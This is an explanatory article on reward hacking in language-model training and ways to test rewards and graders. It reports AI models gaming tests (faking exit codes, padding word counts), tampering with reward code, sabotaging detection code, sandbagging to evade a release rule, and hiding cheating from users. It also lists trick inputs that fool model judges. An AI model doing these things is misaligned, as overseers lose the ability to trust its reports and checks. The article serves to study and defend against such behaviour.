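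Language models also differ from the agents Turner had in mind in 2022, because they have been trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. If a model already reasons about how to score well, training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely, but still expects that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

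Reward hacking doesn't show whether a model wants reward. A model that writes a program to pass the tests without doing the task may want reward, or it may have learned that such programs work. Its written reasoning is also ambiguous, since "this will get a high reward" can be a loose way of saying "this will do well". Tampering with the reward is better evidence. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a Claude model on increasingly serious ways of gaming its tasks and then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It changed the code in well under 1% of trials. That is far from a reliable preference for reward, but it does show that a model can occasionally go from gaming its tasks to tampering with its reward.

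### When learned cheating spreads

Anthropic found a much larger effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that could be cheated in these ways. One trick was to end the test program early with an exit code that signals success.

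The model learned to cheat, and it began to misbehave in situations where it had never received a reward for doing so. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious characters in test scenarios and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks that involved tools.

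Changing the training prompt prevented most of this. When the prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated almost whenever it could, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. A plausible explanation is that rewarding a model for breaking one rule makes it more willing to break others, and that permission prevents this because cheating no longer breaks a rule.

The researchers deliberately gave the model knowledge of the tricks and chose tasks that allowed them, so the experiment doesn't show how often this spreading happens in normal training. It also involved programs rather than factual answers. A model that learns to earn reward from a lenient judge by padding its explanations might not change in the same way, particularly if nothing in its training marks the padding as cheating.

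## Testing a reward before and after training

A developer can find many faults in a reward before training anything. The easiest check is to work out how a few simple policies would score: one that answers every question, one that always abstains, and one that answers only when its confidence is above the intended threshold. If the last policy doesn't score highest, the reward favours the wrong behaviour, however well the training goes.

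Suppose a developer wants a system to answer only when its answer is at least 75% likely to be correct, and so sets an error penalty of 3. The developer also adds 0.3 points for a direct reply, but not for "I don't know". The system's best answer is 90% likely to be correct on each of 50 test questions and 70% likely on each of another 50.

| Policy | Points without the bonus | Points with the bonus |
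|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 20 | 50 |
| Answer only above 0.75 | 30 | 45 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 | 0 |

The bonus makes guessing the best of the three policies, even though it is small compared with the penalty of 3. The developer can test other unwanted policies in the same way, such as always agreeing with the user, listing every plausible answer, or deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

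Comparing always answering with always abstaining also helps identify penalties that might make a model stop answering during training. If a model is right with probability $p$ when it answers, always answering earns more when the penalty is below $p/(1-p)$. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this limit with a small model that got 70.1% of its grade-school mathematics problems right, which puts the limit at about 2.3. The model kept answering in one run with a penalty of about 3 and stopped answering in both runs with a penalty of about 9. They ran similar tests in six other settings, including logic puzzles and programs with bugs, and no model stopped answering in a run with a penalty below the limit. Models also kept answering in some runs with penalties slightly above it, so the limit is cautious.

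### Probing the grader

Next, the developer can give the grader responses that deserve no credit, such as an empty reply, a single symbol, the question repeated back, or a bare claim that the answer is correct. This finds false positives that an ordinary accuracy test misses. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 such tricks on seven model judges, using 471 mathematics problems. One judge, Qwen2.5-7B, was 98.7% accurate on a mixture of ordinary right and wrong answers, but it accepted a lone "{" as correct on 69% of the problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. Another judge, xVerify, was 98.5% accurate and accepted no trick on more than 0.4% of the problems. A much larger judge, Qwen3.6-35B, rejected nearly everything except "{", which it accepted 84.7% of the time.

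A developer should also test the grader on real responses that people have marked by hand. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) did this with 450 records of AI agents carrying out tasks on a simulated phone. A model judge alone agreed with the human marks 72% of the time, and only 53% of the attempts it accepted were successful. A grader that combined exact checks with a model judge agreed 98% of the time, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were successful. These were tasks rather than questions, but a developer can run the same comparison on any grader.

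### Estimating which flaw the model will find first

A trick earns reward only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates. If the model gives $N$ responses in each training step, a share $\hat p$ of them uses the trick, and the judge accepts it with probability FP, the trick's exposure is

$$N\,\hat p\,\text{FP}.$$

A trick's exposure is the number of responses per step that use the trick and are rewarded at the start of training. With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 1% of responses and fools the judge half the time has an exposure of 1.28.

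To test whether exposure predicts what a model learns, researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using GRPO with a model judge as the only source of reward. The original model used the tricks in 19 of 174,760 responses, too few for training to reinforce, so they first fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by tricks. They made three versions of the model, varying the mix so that each trick made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4% in the third. This changed how often the model produced each trick while leaving the judge's flaws the same.

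Of the 36 main runs, 24 trained the three versions with each of four judges, once on hard problems and once on easy ones. Nine more tested three other judges on hard problems, and the last three were controls with no tricks in the fine-tuning data. Every ten steps, Lyu and colleagues collected 200 answers and marked them with a rule-based checker that was not part of the reward. They counted a trick as exploited once the share of wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

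In all 12 runs where the model exploited a trick, the first trick it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs, and the trick that the model produced most often came first in only two.

The judge's acceptance rate alone is much better at the easier task of separating tricks the model exploits from those it doesn't. In pairs with one of each from the 24 runs, it ranked the exploited trick higher 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. A developer who can test only the judge can therefore still learn a lot about which flaws are dangerous.

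In six further runs, tricks made up only 3–3.8% of the fine-tuning data. Each run used two tricks, chosen so that exposure and one of the two rates alone would predict different tricks. Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training, and all six were right. The table shows one run for each pair of tricks.

| Judge | Trick | Model produces it | Judge accepts it | Exposure | Exploited from step |
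|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that a proof exists | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that a proof exists | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

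Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation will begin. In the main runs, exploitation began after about 280 steps divided by the exposure, so halving the exposure roughly doubled the wait. In the six later runs, it began about a third sooner than this rule predicts.

#### The role of hard questions

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the original model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and about 65% of responses to easy ones. GRPO scores each response relative to the others for the same problem, so the normalised reward for an accepted trick was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

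A trick also has to earn more reward than the model's real attempts, which is easier on hard problems, so developers should measure exposure on the hardest training questions. The hard and easy problems in this experiment came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

#### What exposure can miss

Fixing one flaw may just lead the model to exploit another. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning trick in two of the earlier runs, the model exploited a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Exposure had predicted the new trick in one run but not the other. In the run where it was wrong, the judge accepted the predicted trick 30% of the time, compared with 26% for ordinary responses, so the trick brought little advantage.

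A trick with low exposure can also take over later if the judge accepts it more often than the first one. In the table, "Thought process:" began with a third of the exposure of "{" but replaced it by the end of the run. The developer therefore needs to measure exposure again after each fix and as the model changes.

The evidence comes from one small model, 300 training steps and 14 tricks that the researchers already knew. The researchers had to put the tricks into the model, and the controls without the tricks showed no exploitation. The 12 successful predictions came from only three starting versions of the model. Larger models may find tricks that nobody has listed.

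The estimates can also miss rare tricks. Lyu and colleagues estimated how often the model produced each trick from a sample of 4,000 responses, about 5% of the number in one training run. A trick that never appears in a sample of that size could still have an exposure of up to about 0.19. If the timing rule held at exposures that low, the model would need at least 1,500 steps to exploit the trick. These experiments were shorter than that, but a longer training run could reach it.

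### Warning signs during training

Since no list of tricks is complete, the developer also needs a second, more reliable grader that never affects the reward. If the reward rises while the second grader's scores stay flat or fall, the model has probably learned to exploit the first grader. The second grader can be slow or expensive because it only marks a sample. Lyu and colleagues' checker marked 200 answers for every 2,560 that the judge rewarded or rejected, and it agreed with a hand check on 195 of 200 responses. If the developer adds the second grader to the reward, the model can learn to exploit that one too, and comparing the two will no longer be a reliable test.

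Even with a reliable grader, a developer who looks only at the average reward can miss that a model is ceasing to answer, because the average can rise towards zero as this happens. Plotting correct answers, errors and abstentions separately would show this early. Calibration needs its own plot, because a model can become badly overconfident while its accuracy hardly changes.

A fall in the answering rate isn't always permanent, however. In the logic puzzles that Bottman and Oblomkov used, a model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. It earned some reward for saying that the conclusion followed, even without a proof. It earned more for saying that the conclusion didn't follow, but only if it gave a complete list of everything that did. In four runs with rewards just below the limit, the share of unprovable conclusions that the model correctly rejected fell to between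 6% and 48%, then recovered to 68–85%. The model had improved at making the lists, and the share that passed the check rose from 77% to about 87%. When the researchers instead rewarded lists at random, with the same average reward at the start, better lists earned nothing extra and all four runs collapsed.

For a model that can abstain, the corresponding sign is its success rate on the questions it answers. If that rate rises above the answering threshold while the model still answers often, it may recover. If it has almost stopped answering, waiting is unlikely to help.

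The developer also has to look at questions where the rewarded behaviour would be wrong. Bottman and Oblomkov gave two models a reward for finding bugs that was three times as large as needed to make an honest attempt worthwhile. After 100 steps, the models identified 93% and 87% of the buggy programs, which would look like a success on its own. But they recognised only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training.

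### Other penalties and new kinds of question

After training, the developer should ask the same questions with several stated error penalties and with none, to see whether the model adjusts how often it abstains. A test on subjects outside the training set can show whether the model learned to judge its own knowledge or only to refuse certain kinds of question. In both tests, the developer can compare the model's scores with those of the simple policies, since a model that scores worse than answering "I don't know" every time is not worth using at that penalty.

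AA-Omniscience is a public test of this kind from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Models couldn't search for information. The instructions told them to answer only if they were confident, because abstaining was better than being wrong. If a model gives $c$ correct answers and $i$ incorrect ones to $n$ questions, its score is

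$$100\,\frac{c-i}{n}.$$

The test uses the scheme with an error penalty of 1, and gives 0 for both abstentions and partly correct answers. When it came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that always abstained would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, and answered 36% of the questions correctly. One version of GPT-5 got 39% right but about 49% wrong, so it scored about −10.

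Scores have risen a lot since then. By August 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 first with 43. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, so the new results aren't comparable with the old ones. On the revised set of 3,000 questions, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first in early November with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

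The order depends on the penalty. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, so its score of 46 means that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply about 59% correct and 5% wrong. From these numbers, the approximate scores at other penalties are:

| Penalty λ | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 | Abstain on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 | 0 |
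| 1 | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 18 | −130 | 0 |

Claude Fable 5.1 does better than Gemini 4 Carbon when the penalty is below about 0.5, and worse when it is above that. But the models gave all these answers under the same instruction. Claude Fable 5.1 might have abstained more if the instruction had stated a penalty of 9, so measuring how well it adapts would require a new test.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%. The rate is misleading by itself, because a model that never answers has a rate of 0. In August, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the original test, 1%.

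A training reward that combines accuracy with the hallucination rate can penalise a model for learning, a fault that the simple-policy check exposes. Artificial Analysis' general index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model with 68% correct answers, 22% wrong ones and 10% abstentions would earn about 8.4 points from these two components. If it learned the right answer to every question it had declined, it would have 78% correct and 22% wrong. Its hallucination rate would then be 100%, because every question it failed would now be a wrong answer, and its score would fall to 7.8. The two figures are still informative when reported side by side.

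### Rewarding honest confessions

None of these tests shows whether a model knew it was taking a shortcut. One way to find out is to ask it afterwards and reward it for an honest reply. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote a "confession" after giving its answer. The confession listed the instructions the model should have followed, whether it had followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty, and that score never changed the reward for the answer.

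A model that loses points for admitting a shortcut has a reason to hide it. If its answer and its confession are rewarded separately, it can keep what it earned from the shortcut and earn more by admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hard programming task. If the model has a 10% chance of solving the task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, its best strategy is to cheat. If the confession's grader also believes a false denial half the time, an honest admission still earns more as long as the grader accepts it more than half the time, which is likely when the model can point to the line of code where it cheated.

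OpenAI tested this idea by using the same weak judge for answers and confessions. The task was to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required word count after a sentence, whatever its actual length. Its accuracy as scored by the judge rose while its true accuracy fell, but by the end it confessed nearly every time it had missed the required count. Confessions could therefore reveal a fault in the reward that the reward scores don't show.

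Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of the cases where it misbehaved.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say so and to admit that it had broken an instruction. Training made little difference when the model hadn't misbehaved. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, which checked whether the model would deliberately do badly to get around a rule against releasing models that scored too well. In most of these cases the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't admit why.

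Asking for a confession is useful because models often don't volunteer one. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 cases in which AI agents cheated on programming tasks. In 97% of them, the agent recognised in its reasoning that passing the test conflicted with the task's specification. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol told the user at least part of what it had done in only 61% of its 103 cases.

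Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B, which had no confession training, admitted to four traits nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A developer should therefore ask for confessions after good answers as well as bad ones, to measure how often the confessions are false.

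Confession training changes the same parameters that produce the answers, so it could affect the answers even though the rewards are separate. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a small added component that is switched off while the model answers.

For question answering, the main limitation of confessions is that a model can report only the mistakes it detects. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from real confusion, for instance when the model hadn't noticed its mistake. If a model wrongly answers that a bridge opened in 1932 and misses the error, it won't confess it, so the developer still needs calibrated confidence and a reliable grader to catch it.
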